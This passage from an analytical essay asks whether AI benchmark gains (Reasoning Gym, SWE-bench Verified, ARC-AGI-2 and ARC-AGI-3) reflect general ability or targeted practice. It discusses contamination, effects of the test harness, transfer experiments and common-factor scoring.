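Mathematics is a useful subject for such experiments because a program can generate endless problems and check the answers. In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) published more than 100 such programs, covering subjects from algebra to board games. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of the small model Qwen2.5-3B on one category each, then tested the copies on other categories.

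| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Algebra | ARC-style puzzles | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Games | ARC-style puzzles | 6.5% | 4.3% |

Some of these gains are very large for training on another subject. But all the categories come from the same library, and training also rewarded the model for formatting its answers correctly. A model that scores 0.8% in geometry may be losing marks for formatting as well as for its geometry. The large gains probably combine better reasoning with familiarity with the format, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The small losses on ARC-style puzzles show that practice on one kind of abstract problem doesn't necessarily help with another.

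The researchers also trained two models on a mixture of algebra, arithmetic and geometry, then tested them on established mathematics benchmarks. Each model gained half a point on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. On the harder MATH benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while Llama 3.2 3B rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%.

Contamination may explain part of that difference. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave a Qwen2.5 model the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used selection from MATH. The model reproduced the rest word for word for more than half of the problems, but for none of the problems in a test published after the model's release.

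Other researchers had reported that Qwen2.5 models improved on such benchmarks even when they received random rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is correct. On newly generated arithmetic problems, Wu and colleagues found that only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Some of the earlier gains therefore probably came from bringing out material the models had already memorized. The same doubt applies to the Oracle Performance Gap described earlier, because its main experiments also tested Qwen2.5 models on MATH.

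In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other fields. The models' developers had used different data and methods, so the researchers also trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning produced gains that extended to other subjects, while fine-tuning on worked solutions often damaged the model's general abilities.

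### Variety, distance and method

Researchers widely believe that varied tasks teach broader skills. The belief is reasonable, and Patel's first remedy depends on it, but the successful experiments don't test it. They all used varied tasks, and none compared a varied collection with a uniform one of the same size and difficulty.

There is better evidence on how gains vary with distance from the training tasks. TerminalHorizon's fine-tuning added 14 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 2.6 on retail customer service and 1 on GSM8K. The GSM8K gain is hard to interpret because the original model already scored 96.3% and had little room to improve. The model also gained 6.6 points on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, but that is equivalent to only two more correct answers out of 30. Together with the ARC losses in *Reasoning Gym* and the earlier finding that gains fade as problems become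 less like the training, these results suggest that developers should expect the most benefit on tasks similar to those they trained on, although the Toolathlon results show that the benefit can extend further.

The training method matters too, but a developer can't assume that gains from reinforcement learning will transfer to other tasks or that gains from fine-tuning won't. Huan and colleagues' comparison favours reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts and doesn't have to adopt another writer's way of working. Yet *Skill2Env* and TerminalHorizon used fine-tuning and reported gains on every benchmark they tested. Their examples came from long, varied pieces of work rather than from mathematics alone, which may be why the training did less damage.

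### Coding after SWE-bench Verified

Developers have the most practice material for coding, and one of the best-known coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, is already no longer useful. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. Beforehand, the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the slow progress.

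Its staff had experienced programmers review 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One problem asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a correct repair would fail if it used another name. Other tests checked for repairs to bugs that the report didn't mention.

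OpenAI chose these problems because o3 had trouble with them, so the rate of faults in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark. If a model can't solve them without inside knowledge, it can't score much above 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

Some models had information about the benchmark that the problems didn't provide. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned an option that Django's developers had added in a later version and that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used another model to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some fixes. Given only the ID of the username bug, Gemini reproduced the bug report and the exact change that fixed it.

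OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of leaks and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But it didn't measure how much training on other bugs had raised models' scores on either benchmark, which was Sutskever and Karpathy's concern.

Some evidence suggests that coding skill can improve without such targeted practice. The *Skill2Env* tasks came from general instruction files rather than bug reports, yet the model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests repairs in several programming languages, rose from 63.3% to 71.0%. Habits such as checking its work could explain the gain, but so could learning from a teacher model that was much better at these repairs.

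Newer benchmarks also change what counts as a good answer. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many fixes may pass the tests, but some are much better engineered than others. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which judges code changes by whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on it, the best result in the company's comparison.

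That score can't be compared directly with 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, because the tasks and the standard both differ, but it does show plenty of room for improvement at this stricter standard. Training a model only to pass hidden tests would have done little to teach it what maintainers care about, such as whether other people can read the code. But developers can train for that too, by paying experienced maintainers to write checklists for new coding tasks, much as Surge's experts did for its simulated shop.

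## Transfer to tasks that nobody trained for

Evidence of transfer could end the argument about preparation, because sceptics and defenders agree that a model with general skill should also do better at tasks nobody trained it for. Harder coding benchmarks don't end it, since developers can train for those too.

### Two copies of one model

In the cleanest experiment, researchers train two copies of a model, one on benchmark-like data and the other on the same amount of unrelated material, so that the comparison shows the effect of the data's content rather than its quantity. They then give both copies the targeted test and several others, ranked beforehand by how little they have in common with the benchmark-like data.

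If a benchmark tests software repair in Python, the nearest transfer test might be repair in another programming language, and the next might be managing a server. Reconciling two sets of accounts would be farther from the benchmark, and planning a school timetable farther still. Researchers have to choose these tests in advance, because if they tried 20 unrelated tests and the training had no effect on any, about one would still show a gain that passes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

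Suppose the targeted score is 50% without the benchmark-like data and 80% with it. The table gives two possible results on an untargeted test.

| | Without the data | With the data, little transfer | With the data, much transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted test | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Untargeted test | 40% | 43% | 58% |
| Share of the gain that carries over | | 9% | 53% |

The last row uses log-odds rather than percentage points, because scores have a ceiling. A model that already scores 96% can gain at most 4 points, however much it improves. The log-odds of a score *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and they have no upper limit. The share that carries over is:

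share = (rise in log-odds on the untargeted test) / (rise in log-odds on the targeted test)

On the targeted test, the odds of a correct answer rise from 1 to 4, so the log-odds rise by ln 4, or 1.39. On the untargeted test, a rise from 40% to 43% adds 0.12 to the log-odds, which is 9% of the targeted gain. A rise from 40% to 58% adds 0.73, which is 53% of it. If the untargeted test had started at 90%, the same 0.73 would have raised it only to about 95%. Those 5 points would be as much transfer as the 18 points in the table.

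The scale also has a weakness, since a model can improve a good deal before its score moves much if a test mixes very easy questions with very hard ones. Shares of 53% on one test and 40% on another may therefore depend as much on each test's mix of questions as on the model.

Small amounts of transfer are also hard to detect. With 400 questions and independent results, the standard error of the difference between 40% and 43% is about 3.5 points, so the gain could easily be chance. The test would need about 2,200 questions to make a 3-point gain twice its standard error. Giving both copies the same questions usually reduces the number needed, because their results tend to match on the easiest and hardest ones.

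People who think practice mainly teaches the habits of one benchmark should predict a result like 9%, even on tests fairly close to the training, and no transfer to distant ones. Those who think it builds general skill should predict something more like 53%, declining slowly as the tasks become less similar. Both groups should say before the experiment what would change their minds. The result may fall somewhere in between, since small experiments with reinforcement learning have found gains that shrink as tasks differ more from the training but sometimes reach quite different tasks.

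### Why the second copy is usually missing

Only the developer of a commercial model can train a second copy without the benchmark-like data, and it would be expensive. The developer would first have to find all of that data, which may be spread over the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples and hundreds of RL environments. Outsiders can run the experiment on small open models, but a large model may transfer more of what it learns.

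Researchers can more easily control what a finished model learns from a few new tasks. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 240 office tasks built around invented company rules, such as the date on which one firm treats an invoice as expired. No model could know these rules from its earlier training. The tasks come in 24 groups, each with five for practice and five for testing. The test tasks combine rules that the practice tasks introduced separately.

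The agent writes down what it learns from the practice tasks and uses these notes in the test. Its weights don't change, so the baseline is the same agent without the notes. Practice raised accuracy on the test tasks by up to 16.4 percentage points.

The researchers also tested whether notes from one group of tasks helped the agent with another. Notes based on the correct answers worked most reliably within their own group but could make the agent perform worse on other groups. Notes based only on the scores of the agent's own attempts transferred better. This fits the evidence that models often keep more of their general ability when they learn from their own attempts, although here the agent learned through written notes. A small insurer with a few past cases would be in much the same position as the agent, but the experiment can't show what a developer's earlier training contributed to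 the agent's ability to learn.

### Overfitting on knowledge

Outsiders can also get a rough idea of transfer by comparing a model's results on the old and new editions of a benchmark, if the new edition has a different format and came out after the model was finished. The model will have had little chance to practise for the new edition. But that edition may also be harder or need other abilities, so a low score doesn't prove that nothing carried over.

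The ARC-AGI series is the closest public equivalent of such an experiment. The released version of o3 scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2025. ARC Prize (2025) reports that by December, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and a system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54%. ARC Prize considered this real progress in reasoning but also thought that models were "overfitting on knowledge".

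A hidden test exposes ordinary overfitting, but a model that has overfitted on knowledge can pass it. Such a model does reason about new puzzles, but it can solve only those close to what it already knows. If it trained on many puzzles like those in the test, the hidden ones will usually be close enough. It would fail only if the test puzzles differed more from its training data.

Part of ARC Prize's evidence was that Gemini 3 used the ARC colour names unprompted. The model could have learned the colours from a text that only described the puzzles, so this doesn't show that it had practised on them.

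Software around the models also raised scores. In *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, The Decoder reported that Poetiq's system reached 75% on ARC-AGI-2 with GPT-5.2, which had received no special training for it. Poetiq had adjusted the prompt and code that guided the model. One observer objected that the approach was specific to ARC and might not transfer.

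If ARC Prize's account is right, models with high scores on ARC-AGI-2 should do badly on a test that looks different and whose hidden tasks are deliberately unlike the public ones.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions that ARC Prize launched in March 2026, was such a test. The player has to press keys or click on cells, watch what changes, work out what counts as winning and plan a way to get there. Each game has several levels, of which the first is an easy introduction and later ones combine what the player should have learned so far. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

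At launch, the best models could hardly play the games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4% and GPT-5.4 0.2%. The next table shows later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date listed, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.9% (62.7% with the standard harness) |
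| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 17 October | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.6% |

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how efficiently a model plays as well as whether it finishes levels, so they aren't the share of games it won. Because the scoring squares efficiency, a model that finished every level with 26% more moves than the human baseline would score about 63%, and one that used 3.6 times as many moves as the baseline would score under 8%. A low score can therefore mean inefficient play, failure or a mixture of the two, so the log-odds calculation above doesn't apply.

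GPT-5.6, DeepSeek and Inkling did well on ARC-AGI-2, but little of that success carried over to games, which fits ARC Prize's prediction. However, games, unlike grid puzzles, also require a player to remember what happened many moves ago. A model might reason well about a new game and still do badly because it loses track of its conclusions.

In May, ARC Prize looked for the causes of failure in 160 recorded attempts by two earlier models. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common problems. The models often noticed what a control did but didn't work out how to use it to win. They also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules from those games. And they sometimes won a level with a mistaken idea of how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported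 its character. It never recovered on the second level, where it had to match and push shapes.

In the second of these problems, earlier training did harm because the models' knowledge of many games led them away from the problem's actual rules. Broad experience doesn't guarantee transfer, since a model can apply the wrong part of it.

### How much of the score was memory

OpenAI thought that something other than GPT-5.6's ability was holding its score down. The same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, so it seemed unlikely that simple games were too hard for it. The conjecture is that any network that stays connected when any single link is cut has a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice.

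OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the model's lower scores to the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after each move. The model had to work out the game again with only a record of moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it.

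On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced only a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average person who tested the games would score 48%. The forgetting may also partly explain why GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing, as ARC Prize had observed.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's new score of 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But OpenAI used the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones ARC Prize uses for its official scores. GPT-5.6 had scored 7.8% on the hidden games. If OpenAI's settings had raised that score by the same proportion as on the public games, it would have been about 22%, still below Opus 5's.

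Chollet accepted the settings. He told critics that general settings available to every customer are fair, but that a harness made for the benchmark, or with knowledge of its format built in, is not allowed. He thought results might not be comparable when companies use different settings, but found this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost. His rule is also sensible for judging transfer, because a setting that helps a model remember any long conversation isn't preparation for ARC-AGI-3.

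When GPT-6 Astra appeared in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The second, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives the results for different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
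|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning added 24 points with the standard harness but almost nothing with the adapter. With the standard harness, the model may have spent much of the extra reasoning rebuilding what it had forgotten. The best run with the adapter cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

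Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had made this comparison itself, and gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6, which is still a very large improvement. The gap was also large when the models' memory was preserved, with Astra scoring 99.9% on the hidden games and GPT-5.6 scoring 38.3% on the easier public ones.

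The small changes in OpenAI's published figure matter much less. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that a draft for journalists gave 98.6% and the final post gave 99.99%. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to a different run.

### General ability or practice at games?

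Astra's result has two main explanations. Its general ability to learn unfamiliar things may have grown, or OpenAI may have trained it on games in the ARC-AGI-3 format after the format became public.

OpenAI had enough time to train Astra on lookalike tasks. ARC Prize was already offering preview games in December 2025, and Astra appeared more than five months after the full launch. ARC Prize had also explained how a developer could have a model generate such tasks and train on them in a loop. Other companies soon caught up. Gemini 4 Argon was listed at 97.5% in October and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% in November, so the same question applies to those companies.

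OpenAI appears not to have said whether Astra trained on ARC-AGI-3 games or imitations of them. Its post about GPT-5.6's two settings discusses only the harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act public summary of training content* names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and describes other public datasets by broad categories, such as scientific content and source code. Those categories could include a collection of practice games, but OpenAI may not have used any.

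Experiments with unchanged models favour the first explanation, at least in part. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema, which has a model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 scored 95% on the public games, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99%.

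Those figures are somewhat inflated. When the first attempt at a game scored below 80, the researchers ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score. They also had access to the public games while building the harness. But GPT-5.6 scored only 13.3% on the same games with the standard harness, and it was not trained further between the two tests. By July, GPT-5.6 therefore already had most of what a model needs to play these games well, but it needed a better memory and a better method to use it.

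Astra seems to use a similar method without being told to. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. It needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. OpenAI could have taught it this habit with practice games, or it might have learned the habit from programming or scientific problems, which reward forming a theory and checking it.

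The Next Web reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. A sceptic could take this as a sign of heavy practice, because people who play well without stopping to think have usually played something similar before. But the setting limits the model's private reasoning, and Astra might still have worked things out in its visible replies.

Astra's results on other tests were mixed, although you might expect improvement on many of them if it had become much better at learning in general. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its index of many benchmarks, the same score as its predecessor, according to The Next Web. Astra did better on long pieces of office work and was less likely to invent facts, but it did worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. The firm replaced the index with a harder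 version the next day, so the old one may no longer have separated the best models well.

This evidence counts against a large improvement across all abilities. It is consistent with a large improvement in one fairly broad ability, learning the rules of an unfamiliar situation by acting in it, which most of the older benchmarks barely test. It is also consistent with practice on games. Even if practice explains the improvement, some transfer took place, because the hidden games were designed to differ from the 25 public ones. A model that had practised on imitations of the public games would still have had to deal with new rules.

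ARC Prize did not claim that the result proved general intelligence. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

### Systems built for the contest

The foundation's 2026 competition shows how much deliberate preparation can raise scores. The foundation announced the results on 4 December, and Faisal (2026) reports them in *ARC Prize 2026*. Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. The winning systems run offline, so they can't use a large commercial model during the test.

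The contest rewards only success on ARC puzzles, so the winners had no reason to make their systems good at anything else. Yet Chen's score is close to those of the leading general-purpose models. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore weak evidence of general ability by itself, because a system built for the puzzles can get one too. Some much simpler systems also do better than one might expect. A model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the competition's public leaderboard. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report 13.3% on the public puzzles for a program with no neural network.

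It doesn't follow that Astra or Claude reached their scores in the same way. A calculator and a mathematician can both multiply large numbers, but the mathematician can do much more. But showing that a commercial model is more like the mathematician requires pointing to the other things it can do.

Specialized systems are less successful on ARC-AGI-3, though the gap is smaller than its designers might have hoped. Tufa Labs won that part of the competition with 72.6%. The general-purpose models still do better when their memory is preserved, but Faisal reports that with the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%. The contest used a different set of hidden games, so small differences between these scores and Tufa's mean little.

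### Problems with no known answer

Open problems in mathematics offer another kind of evidence. Contamination can't explain a model's success on them, because no solution existed to train on. Faisal lists two 2026 proofs that ARC Prize singled out. OpenAI produced one for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

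These proofs disprove the most extreme form of scepticism, that models only repeat or lightly adapt what they have read. They are also better evidence than any exam score, because an examiner has to know the answers in advance. Mathematicians had tried for generations to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so its proof can't have been just a routine variation on a published method.

Open problems in mathematics are only partly untargeted tasks, because developers train heavily on mathematics, where problems are plentiful and a program can check many of the answers. A new proof is much harder than the training problems but similar to them in subject and method, so it shows that training on mathematics can lead to original mathematics. It is much weaker evidence that the same training helps with a labour dispute or badly kept accounts.

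GPT-5.6 could settle a famous conjecture, but in July 2026 it scored 7.8% on games that members of the public could finish. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* asked whether the low score was an artefact that would disappear once models had better memories or understood unfamiliar games better. OpenAI's experiment partly supported this idea, but even with its memory preserved, GPT-5.6 scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person. Its ability in mathematics had not fully carried over to playing simple games efficiently, even though both depend on forming and testing ideas.

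ARC Prize sees a stronger connection. According to Faisal, it argues that the proofs draw on the same abilities as its games: choosing goals, planning, remembering and exploring. Astra's record is consistent with this, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped solve open problems and scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that either ability produced the other. To test whether training on mathematics improves play, a developer would have to train one copy of the model with mathematics and another without it, then compare how they play.

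### One factor behind many scores

In the experiments with equal practice, a single number summarized much of the difference between models. Epoch AI similarly combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. If each benchmark measured only practice on its own material, scores on different benchmarks might be expected to correlate weakly. A strong common factor therefore looks like evidence of a general ability that raises scores on all of them.

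Differences in spending could produce the same pattern. Suppose one developer spends $10 million on practice for each of 20 benchmarks and another spends $1 million on each. The first developer's model will probably score higher on all 20. Even if practice for one benchmark didn't help with any of the others, a statistician would find a single factor behind the results, and that factor would measure the developers' budgets.

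OpenAI's launch post for Astra reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking. It is hard to tell whether high scores on such different tests come from a broad gain in ability or from three teams, each working on its own target.

Zhou and colleagues, who rated questions on 18 scales of difficulty, also object to common factors because the factors are hard to interpret and depend strongly on which models and benchmarks go into the calculation. A model's average score on one benchmark is also a poor guide to its scores on others. The researchers note that DeepSeek-R1's score of 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition does not reliably predict its scores on other mathematics benchmarks.

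A common factor is much stronger evidence of general skill if it predicts results on a later test. ARC-AGI-3 is a discouraging example. Astra scored level with its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's index, but 55 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness. The index may have missed a real ability that the ARC-AGI-3 games require, or the games may reward practice that the index doesn't measure. Either way, a reader could not have used the index to forecast the ARC-AGI-3 score.

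The next chance for such a forecast is the launch of ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans for the first quarter of 2027. Its tasks are meant to require a model to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones. The most useful scores will come from models completed before anyone outside the foundation has seen the format. If ARC Prize tests these models on launch day with their memory preserved, and tests them again unchanged when their successors arrive, readers will at least be able to separate improvements in the harness from improvements in the models, but they will still need the developers to say what the successors trained on.
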